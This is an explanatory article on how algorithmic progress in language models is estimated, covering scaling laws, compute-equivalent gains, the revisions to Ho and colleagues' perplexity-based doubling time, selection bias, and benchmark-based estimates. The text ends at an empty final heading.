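# Historical trends in algorithmic progress in language models, and how limited data and changing data distort them

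## What algorithmic progress means and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Language models have improved since 2012 partly because developers used far more computation to train them, and partly because better methods and better text let developers achieve more with the same computation. Research on algorithmic progress tries to measure the second contribution. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Forecasts of AI often rely on such estimates, so it matters what they measure, but this is hard to determine.

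### Loss, parameters and training compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), for instance, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that do come next get higher probabilities.

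Language models are usually scored by cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token of a test text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens, in units called nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 20, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Both depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so neither means much without that information. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some constants in their fits have no fundamental meaning for this reason.

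Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. A simple rule gives it closely enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the run processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

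Conventions for calculating training compute differ slightly. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. The figure normally covers only the final run, not the failed experiments before it.

### The scaling law

Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

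L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor of that particular body of text would have, because the next word of a sentence can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

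Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of those runs, which they recovered from a published plot. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the parameter penalty by 2.2.

Two models with roughly equal compute show the trade-off. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but 300 billion training tokens, too few for a model of its size. The formula gives it a parameter penalty of 0.050, a data penalty of 0.132 and a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for a parameter penalty of 0.082, a data penalty of 0.075 and a loss of 1.97.

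The exact values of the fitted constants are somewhat uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated E at 1.69 and β at 0.285. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to an optimiser that stopped too early, made worse by rounding in the printed values, and showed that it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. Even in the corrected fit, B has a standard error of 1,293. The advice to grow parameters and tokens in equal proportion has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after perturbing the original analysis.

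### From a loss to a rate of progress

Most people can't interpret a loss difference of 0.03, such as the one between Gopher and Chinchilla. Researchers therefore convert performance into compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers by holding performance fixed and counting the operations that each newer method needed to reach it. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44.

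Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called such a ratio the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In their method, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new one, using the same compute C for both, and record the performance of each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's better result. The gain is C′/C.

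The same comparison works at a fixed loss. Suppose an older method reaches some loss with 10^20 FLOP and a newer one reaches it with 2.5 × 10^19, a gain of 4. If the methods are two years apart, the gain has doubled twice in that time, so the doubling time is one year. In general, the doubling time is the interval between the methods divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain. A doubling time of eight months corresponds to a gain of about 2.8 per year. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain, so a run of 10^20 FLOP with the newer method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^20 FLOP. This figure is meaningful only relative to a reference algorithm, which here is the older method.

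Gopher and Chinchilla are a real example. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, would reach Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher by the 6ND formula. A better split between parameters and data would therefore halve the compute, even though the difference in loss looks small.

The ratio depends partly on how well developers had tuned the old method. AlexNet was trained for 90 epochs, or full passes through the dataset, but reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if its developers had stopped there. The ratio also depends on the target performance level. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that in image classification the halving time can differ tenfold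 depending on the performance threshold. It adds that the factor by which an old method's compute must increase to match a new method may differ from the factor by which the new method can reduce compute while matching the old one, though people often treat the two as the same. Both problems arise only if a gain is scale-dependent, meaning that its factor varies with the level of compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitted a statistical model across all performance levels instead of picking a threshold. They estimated a doubling time of about nine months for image classification, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

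Effective compute also relies on a hypothetical experiment. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They explained this figure by imagining 2012 models scaled up to 2018 capabilities with more compute, more data and some tuning. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledged, because it assumes that efficiency gains for one classifier at AlexNet's level also apply to quite different systems at far larger scale.

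### What "algorithmic" includes

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so they include gains from better training text, which is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Ho and colleagues state that their measured savings mix better algorithms with better data and that their model cannot separate the two. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that this makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for these combined gains, though Millidge also saw signs that new methods, including the optimiser Muon, had begun to contribute more. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data.

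"Algorithmic progress" is still the common term, and readers can assume it includes data unless a study specifies otherwise. Researchers who want to separate algorithms from data use the term "model recipe" for everything about a training run except its data: architecture, optimiser, initialisation, schedule and settings. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for example, reports an experiment that pairs recipes and text collections from different years.

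The largest change in recipe since 2012 was the move from LSTMs to the transformer architecture. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before 2017, process a text one token at a time and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. The transformer, introduced in 2017, instead uses attention, which connects each token directly to the earlier tokens in its context. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones. Hernandez and Brown calculated that a transformer matched a 2014 machine translation system with 61 times less compute.

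Most estimates concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict tokens over a huge body of text. Post-training follows, and includes methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues studied a wider class of "post-training enhancements", which also includes prompting and tool use. Using other groups' published results, they estimated that most of these enhancements improved performance on the relevant benchmarks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute. Such gains are often narrow, as when a model learns to use a calculator. Ho and colleagues exclude all of these enhancements. Measuring some of their effect requires a metric other than loss, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a capability score built from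 many benchmarks.

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of running a finished model but may not change the cost of training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and notes that only two of them concern training. The agreement among the three is therefore very weak evidence that they are correct.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, makes both measures harder to interpret. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The 3% figure, like most compute counts, omits the compute used to train the teacher.

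### Confounding

If a transformer from 2022 has a much lower loss than an LSTM from 2016, the difference may not come from the method alone. The transformer's developers also had far more compute, different training text and quite possibly a different test procedure, each of which can lower the loss. This is confounding, where several causes vary together and the data cannot show which of them produced the effect. More models help only if the causes sometimes vary separately, which they seldom do in the published record. Ho and colleagues list among their limitations that new methods and larger scale tended to arrive together. They also allow that researchers may have drifted towards more favourable ways of evaluating their models.

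In the earlier example, the newer method had a gain of 4. Suppose it also used cleaner training text, which alone accounts for a factor of 2. The method itself then accounts for only the other factor of 2, and its doubling time is two years instead of one. An ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component and leaves the rest unchanged, could separate the two effects, but a list of published scores could not.

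Three confounds matter most for language models. First, developers changed the text they trained and tested on over the years, which also changed the distribution shift, or mismatch between training and test text. Second, many early models had so little text that their training was data-constrained, meaning that the supply of distinct text, rather than compute, limited performance. Third, some methods help more as compute grows, so measured efficiency can rise because developers use more compute, even without any new idea.

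## Estimates from the published perplexity record

Researchers have reported perplexity on the same few test texts for many years, so published papers contain a long record of how language models improved. Ho and colleagues used this record to estimate that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. They fitted one formula to models that differ in size, training data and date, and calculated the rate of progress from the formula's constants. The method grew out of earlier work on image classifiers.

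### Earlier estimates for image classification

Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet by rerunning old and new methods. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes how they re-implemented 15 popular open-source classifiers and changed few of the settings. They trained and tested all the models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so differences in data could not explain the result.

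The result depends on the target, however, because an early model may reach an easy target with a little more compute but need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu instead ran a regression on published results, starting from an existing collection of 124 classifiers. They modeled each classifier's accuracy as a function of its compute, number of training images and publication year. The year terms captured how much further a given amount of compute or data went in later years. Their nine-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The gains came almost entirely from better use of compute, and the yearly improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

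This regression uses far more of the record than a single threshold does. But nobody reran the models under common conditions, so the year terms can include the effects of anything that changed over time.

### The language model data

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers, including 25 that they evaluated themselves. The perplexity scores come from three benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Penn Treebank is older and smaller, and consists mostly of newspaper text.

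A model was usable only if its test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size were all available. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 met this condition, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute. The main analysis keeps at most three models per paper, so that models from one large family aren't all treated as independent observations. It also leaves out models that rely on retrieval, pruning or distillation, because Ho and colleagues expected these to scale differently.

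In this analysis, D is the size of the training dataset, not the number of tokens processed during training. The two differ when a model trains on the same text more than once, as many early models did.

### A scaling law with year terms

The formula starts from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and lets both penalties shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

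Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The new constants α_year and β_year set how fast the two penalties fall each year when model size and dataset stay the same.

Better methods reduce the penalty for limited model size, which is equivalent to adding parameters. Suppose this equivalent growth occurs at a rate g_N per year, so that after t years of progress a model with N parameters performs like an older model with N × e^(g_N × t) parameters. Raising this to the power α multiplies the growth rate by α, so α_year = α × g_N and g_N = α_year/α. Similarly, g_D = β_year/β for data. Each rate of progress is therefore the yearly fall in a penalty divided by a scaling exponent.

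A quantity that grows at rate g doubles in (ln 2)/g years. The doubling times for parameter efficiency and data efficiency are therefore:

T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum g_N + g_D. Since doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, or

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Such a formula can take many forms. The constants A and B could differ between benchmarks, progress could affect only parameters or only data, and transformers could have their own exponents. Ho and colleagues compared 90 specifications, combining 15 such structures with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls the constants towards zero. They tested each specification by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the formula to all the models except one, predicting the loss of the missing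 model, and repeating this for every model.

Their preferred formula has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but a single set of exponents and yearly rates. Its mean squared error on the held-out models was 0.0486. Another formula had an error of 0.0485 but needed two more constants and gave different rates for different benchmarks. Formulas that left out progress over time had errors of 0.063 or more. The publication date therefore helps predict a model's loss even when the model's size and dataset are known. This is good evidence that something other than scale improved, but it cannot show what.

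A formula in which progress changed only the scaling exponents also had an error of about 0.063. Ho and colleagues inferred that changes in the exponents had contributed little. Experiments on scale dependence can test this more directly.

### The published coefficients

In the first version of their study, Ho and colleagues give these values for the four constants that determine the doubling time:

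| Constant | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α (parameters) | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β (data) | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| β_year | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

The doubling time for parameter efficiency is (0.068/0.004) × ln 2, or about 11.8 years. For data efficiency it is (0.040/0.036) × ln 2, or about 0.77 years. Together they give

T_C = 1/(1/11.8 + 1/0.77) ≈ 0.72 years ≈ 8.7 months

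The reported figure is slightly different, at 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It is the median of 100 bootstrap fits, each to a random resample of the models. Ho and colleagues also used a numerical method, which gave 8.6 months. They calculated how much doubling compute would lower the loss if developers split the compute optimally between parameters and data, and then how long algorithmic progress would take to achieve the same reduction.

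On these point estimates, about 94% of the growth in effective compute comes from better use of data and only 6% from better use of parameters. The image classification study found the opposite pattern, with almost no progress in the use of data.

### The revised estimates

The version published at NeurIPS later in 2024 has different numbers and wider intervals. Ho and colleagues had rechecked their dataset and corrected errors. They had also changed how they combined results from different formulas, from pooling the ten specifications that predicted best to pooling one for each structure. The new method better represents the uncertainty about which structure is right.

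| Estimate | First version (95% intervals) | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (95%: 2.4 to 14.8) |
| Doubling time, pooled formulas | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (95%: 0.9 to 24.6) |
| Doubling time, allowing for correlation between models in the same paper | 8.1 months (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 months (90%: 1.5 to 9.9) |
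| Doubling time, with an irreducible loss term | 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 months (90%: 2.4 to 10.8) |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (90%: 4.3 to 34.5) |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version still gives a doubling time of about eight months, but Ho and colleagues now attach a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The range of 5 to 14 months in Epoch AI's summary of the study comes from the first version. A doubling time of 22 months means compute efficiency improves about 1.5-fold per year, while a doubling time of 2 months means it improves 64-fold. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the very fast end of their intervals and report it for transparency.

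The preferred estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which shows how sensitive the method is. The yearly coefficient for data, β_year, rose only from 0.036 to 0.038, but the exponent β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Because β_year is divided by β, this small change shortens the doubling time for data efficiency from about 9.2 months to 6.6.

Ho and colleagues also tried Hernandez and Brown's approach, looking for later models that matched a given older model with less compute. In the first version of their paper, the halving time was 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. After the corrections, they reported 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi. These comparisons use few models and depend on the choice of target, so Ho and colleagues don't rely on them. Still, the revised figures are about two to three times as long as the 6.1 months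 from the preferred formula, so the simpler method no longer gives that estimate much support.

The data provide little evidence on whether progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year, testing each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of acceleration, and that a modest acceleration could easily go undetected in their data.

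### Scaling, algorithms and the transformer

The fitted formula can also divide an improvement in performance between scale and algorithms. These effects interact, so the contribution of extra data, for example, depends on whether it comes before or after the algorithmic improvements. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors.

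By this measure, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and algorithms account for the rest. The algorithmic share is largest (41%) between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and smallest (5%) between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 (2019). Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, it is about 19%.

These shares depend on the same coefficients as the doubling time, and the NeurIPS version describes them as illustrative. They also depend on how the preferred formula represents algorithms, which is only by date, with no information about architecture. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer, the calculation attributes 79% of the improvement to extra parameters and 21% to algorithms. It would attribute the same 21% to algorithms for any two models with those dates, sizes and datasets, even if both were LSTMs.

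To estimate the effect of the transformer itself, Ho and colleagues added a constant that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer. The dataset had 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. Transformers had a 4.6% lower loss than other models of the same size, dataset and date. They estimated that another architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up this difference. This compute-equivalent gain has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

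A 4.6% difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute because the fitted exponents are small, at 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 1.5%, so lowering it by 4.6% takes about three doublings. An unrelated difference of a few per cent in loss between the transformers and the other models, such as one caused by a change in training text or tokenisation, would therefore also have a large effect on the estimated gain.

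Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Their estimate is a single average over the architectures and scales in the dataset. The calculation assumes 10^25 FLOP of compute, the level of the largest recent models, but the gain is almost the same at 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 6.6. The gain changes so little partly because the formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage.

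### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

If effective compute doubles every seven or eight months, the gains over a decade are very large. Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for somewhat more than half of that rise.

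Ho and colleagues never observe a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000, in their data. They think this is unsurprising, because observing one would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, and hardly any existed. No pair of models in the dataset can therefore confirm the 22,000 figure, which comes from compounding an average rate over many years and assuming that gains at one scale carry over to others. Ho and colleagues point out that some innovations stop helping as models grow while others help only large models, and that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method.

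The single figure also has a large statistical uncertainty. The first version's 95% interval includes doubling times of both 4.5 and 14.3 months. Over nine years, a doubling time of 4.5 months gives a gain of about 17 million-fold, and one of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold.

### What the regression can identify

Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero. The interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. The doubling time for effective compute is still statistically significant, because the errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel. Bootstrap fits with a high α_year usually have a low β_year, and vice versa. The sum of the two coefficients was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 fits.

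The finding that nearly all progress came from better use of data deserves little weight, because parameters and datasets both grew over the years. The record shows fairly clearly that losses fell by more than this growth explains, but it contains little information about whether the penalty for limited parameters or the penalty for limited data shrank. With the published exponents, pairing the lowest α_year in the table with the highest β_year implies that parameter efficiency got worse every year, that data efficiency more than made up for it, and that effective compute doubled every 7 months. Pairing the highest α_year with the lowest β_year reverses the roles and gives a doubling time of 20 months.

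Much of the evidence for progress also depends on having both transformers and older architectures in the sample. When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to non-transformer models alone, the estimated doubling time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means methods got worse. Dropping the transformers removed almost half the models, so a wide interval is expected, but the remaining data cannot establish that there was any progress.

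One discarded formula shows how a small exponent can lead to an estimate of very fast progress. It replaced the two penalties with a single penalty that depends on total compute. The fitted exponent was only 0.004, and the estimated doubling time was between one and five months. Ho and colleagues rejected the formula because it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and because it predicted poorly. Its error was 0.72 in the first version of the paper, far above that of every other formula, but 0.055 in the NeurIPS version, below that of the formulas without progress. Their first reason is still convincing, but the lower error makes the second much weaker.

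### Selection bias

The exponents cause a further problem if developers' choices of scale depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula of Ho and colleagues makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. In reality some are ahead of others, and a developer that knows its algorithms are good, perhaps from small experiments, may choose a different amount of data or compute.

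Whitfill analyses this in a simplified case where the model is so large that only data limits performance, and where the irreducible loss is zero. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here ε is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the date doesn't explain. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with the date. A regression on published models includes D and Y but not ε, because nobody has measured it. If ε is correlated with D, the estimates of β and β_year are both biased.

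Suppose developers with more data than others in the same year also have better algorithms. Their models have lower losses for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data, so its estimate of β is too high. Because datasets also grew over time, the regression then attributes too much of the improvement over the years to this growth, and its estimate of β_year is too low. The estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is therefore too low. If developers with more data have worse algorithms, both errors reverse and the estimated rate is too high.

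Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate of progress always has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε, provided four conditions hold. Three are easy to accept, namely that datasets grew over time, more data lowers the loss, and algorithms improved. The fourth is that the covariance between ln D and ε is not so negative that it outweighs the variance in ln D left after removing its time trend. Otherwise, the estimated β would be zero or negative.

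The sign of that covariance is unknown, and Whitfill gives a reason for each possibility. An organisation that is good at collecting and processing data may well be good at algorithms too, which would make the covariance positive. But a developer whose algorithms are already good enough to produce the leading model has less reason to pay for a larger dataset, which would make it negative.

The bias could be large in either direction. Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, a β of 0.37 and a true rate of progress of 45% per year. The regression's average estimate was 16.5% per year when the correlation between dataset size and the unmeasured part of quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these figures depend heavily on how much developers are assumed to differ.

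### The ninefold figure

Whitfill also looks for evidence of the bias's direction. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed are free of this kind of selection. Besiroglu and colleagues refit such experiments and found a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and selection explains the difference, the denominator of β_year/β is about nine times too small. Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine, but adds that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

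The earlier worked example shows how much is at stake. With β at 0.37 and the other three constants unchanged, T_D is (0.37/0.036) × ln 2, or about 7.1 years, and

T_C = 1/(1/11.8 + 1/7.1) ≈ 4.4 years

The doubling time becomes six times as long, rather than nine times, because progress in the use of parameters stays the same. Over nine years, the gain would be about 4-fold instead of about 5,600-fold.

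But if β is raised, β_year has to be lowered, because in Whitfill's simplified case the record fixes the total yearly fall in the loss, which is β_year plus β times the growth rate of datasets. The two simulation results above imply that datasets in the sample grew by a factor of about 2.6 per year, or 0.95 in natural logarithms. With the published coefficients, the total yearly fall is 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95, or about 0.074, which means losses fell by about 7% per year. With a β of 0.37, the growth of datasets alone would have cut losses by about 30% per year. To bring this back to 7%, algorithms would have had to get much worse every year, which contradicts Whitfill's assumption that they improved. Selection bias therefore can't fully explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

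The same arithmetic shows that much smaller errors in β would matter. If the true β were 0.05 instead of 0.04, β_year would fall to about 0.027 and the doubling time for data efficiency would rise from 0.77 to 1.3 years. If β were 0.062, the top of the published interval, the doubling time would be almost three years. At about 0.078, estimated progress would be zero. These figures apply only to the simplified case, but they show why selection could badly distort the estimate even if the factor of nine is wrong.

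Most of the gap more likely arises because the two exponents describe different quantities. In the experiments, β describes how fast the data penalty falls, and that penalty is added to a constant irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula sets the irreducible loss to zero, so its two penalties have to account for the entire loss. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 100 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens has a loss of 3.07, of which the data penalty is 0.46. With ten times more data, the penalty falls to 0.20 and the loss to 2.81. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.37 for the penalty but only 0.04 for the total loss.

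If this is why Ho and colleagues found a small β, their estimated rate of progress could still be about right. A year of better algorithms would also produce a small proportional change in the total loss, so β_year would be too small by a similar factor, and the ratio β_year/β would barely change.

Ho and colleagues discussed their small exponents in 2024, before Whitfill's note. They pointed out that about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which have small exponents, and of Hoffmann and colleagues, which have large ones, predict similar slopes, so the data Ho and colleagues used can't easily distinguish the two. This reasonable explanation weakens the case for reading the low β as a sign of selection.

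Their other check is less helpful. They added an irreducible loss term to the formula and found a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.7, close to the original estimate. The exponents also stayed the same. However, the fitted irreducible loss was approximately zero for WikiText-103 and only about 0.1 nats for Penn Treebank, compared with Besiroglu and colleagues' value of 1.82. Their value comes from different text with different tokens, so the two need not agree, but an irreducible loss of zero would mean that a perfect model could predict every word of Wikipedia with certainty. The check in effect refitted the original formula, so it doesn't show what the doubling time would be with a realistic irreducible loss. It also couldn't remove selection bias, because a constant added to the loss contains no information about which developers had better algorithms.

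Whitfill's general objection therefore still holds, although the evidence for a ninefold overstatement is weak. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove the bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or using variation in compute that is unrelated to the quality of a developer's algorithms.

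## Estimates from benchmark scores of recent models

The perplexity data in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, write code or reason step by step. Learning these skills does not necessarily improve a model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Newer studies therefore use benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as science, coding and mathematics. A model's score is usually the share it gets right.

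Studies that use benchmark scores of recent models give central estimates from about 3× to 60× per year, compared with 2.8× for a doubling time of eight months. These estimates are also more uncertain, because the studies cover only a few years and few models.

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only within a narrow range of ability. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. Strong recent models all answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, so they can't cover a decade as WikiText did.

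Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from benchmark scores in two main ways. They can fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and time, or choose a fixed score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Epoch AI calls these the "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph" approaches, respectively. Both need a score, a release date and a compute figure for every model, and developers often keep the compute figure secret.

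### One scale for many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a team that included Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 perplexity study, put models and benchmarks on a common scale. The team assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Overlaps between benchmarks make it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

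The team then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the model's algorithmic quality. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within a family, because these share the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the team calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 per year, which is equivalent to a gain of about 6× per year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

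This gain is very sensitive to k, which twelve models determine. The original Llama family has a k of 0.18 and implies 5× per year, Llama 2 has 0.20 and implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 has 0.12 and implies 20×. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Other ways of analysing the data gave quite different answers:

| Calculation | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
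| Main estimate, following the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Following the models with the highest algorithmic quality | 9× | 3× to 40× across families |
| k from all models, following the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| k from all models, following the highest algorithmic quality | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× (95%) |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
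| Least compute within a narrow band of capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |

The two lowest estimates are probably too low. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all models attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. This raises k to 0.22 and lowers the estimated progress. Adding release date to the regression is meant to correct for this, and the resulting 20× implies a k of only about 0.12. But compute and release date are so closely correlated that the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The perplexity regressions had the same weakness.

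### An estimate from the length of tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

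Whitfill and colleagues started from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute, without specifying how. They also assumed that algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments. Since the time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, they concluded that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ. Its growth rate is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so

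growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of time horizon)/γ − growth of training compute

They estimated γ by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, much as the Rosetta Stone team estimated k. Their result was about 3.5× per year. Epoch AI lists it as 3×, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

A single value of γ fitted both families fairly well, but Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and METR tested the Llama models less carefully than usual. The gains from compute also levelled off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The estimate also isn't fully independent of the 6× figure, since both use Llama 3.1 to estimate how much compute helps.

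### The least compute for a fixed score

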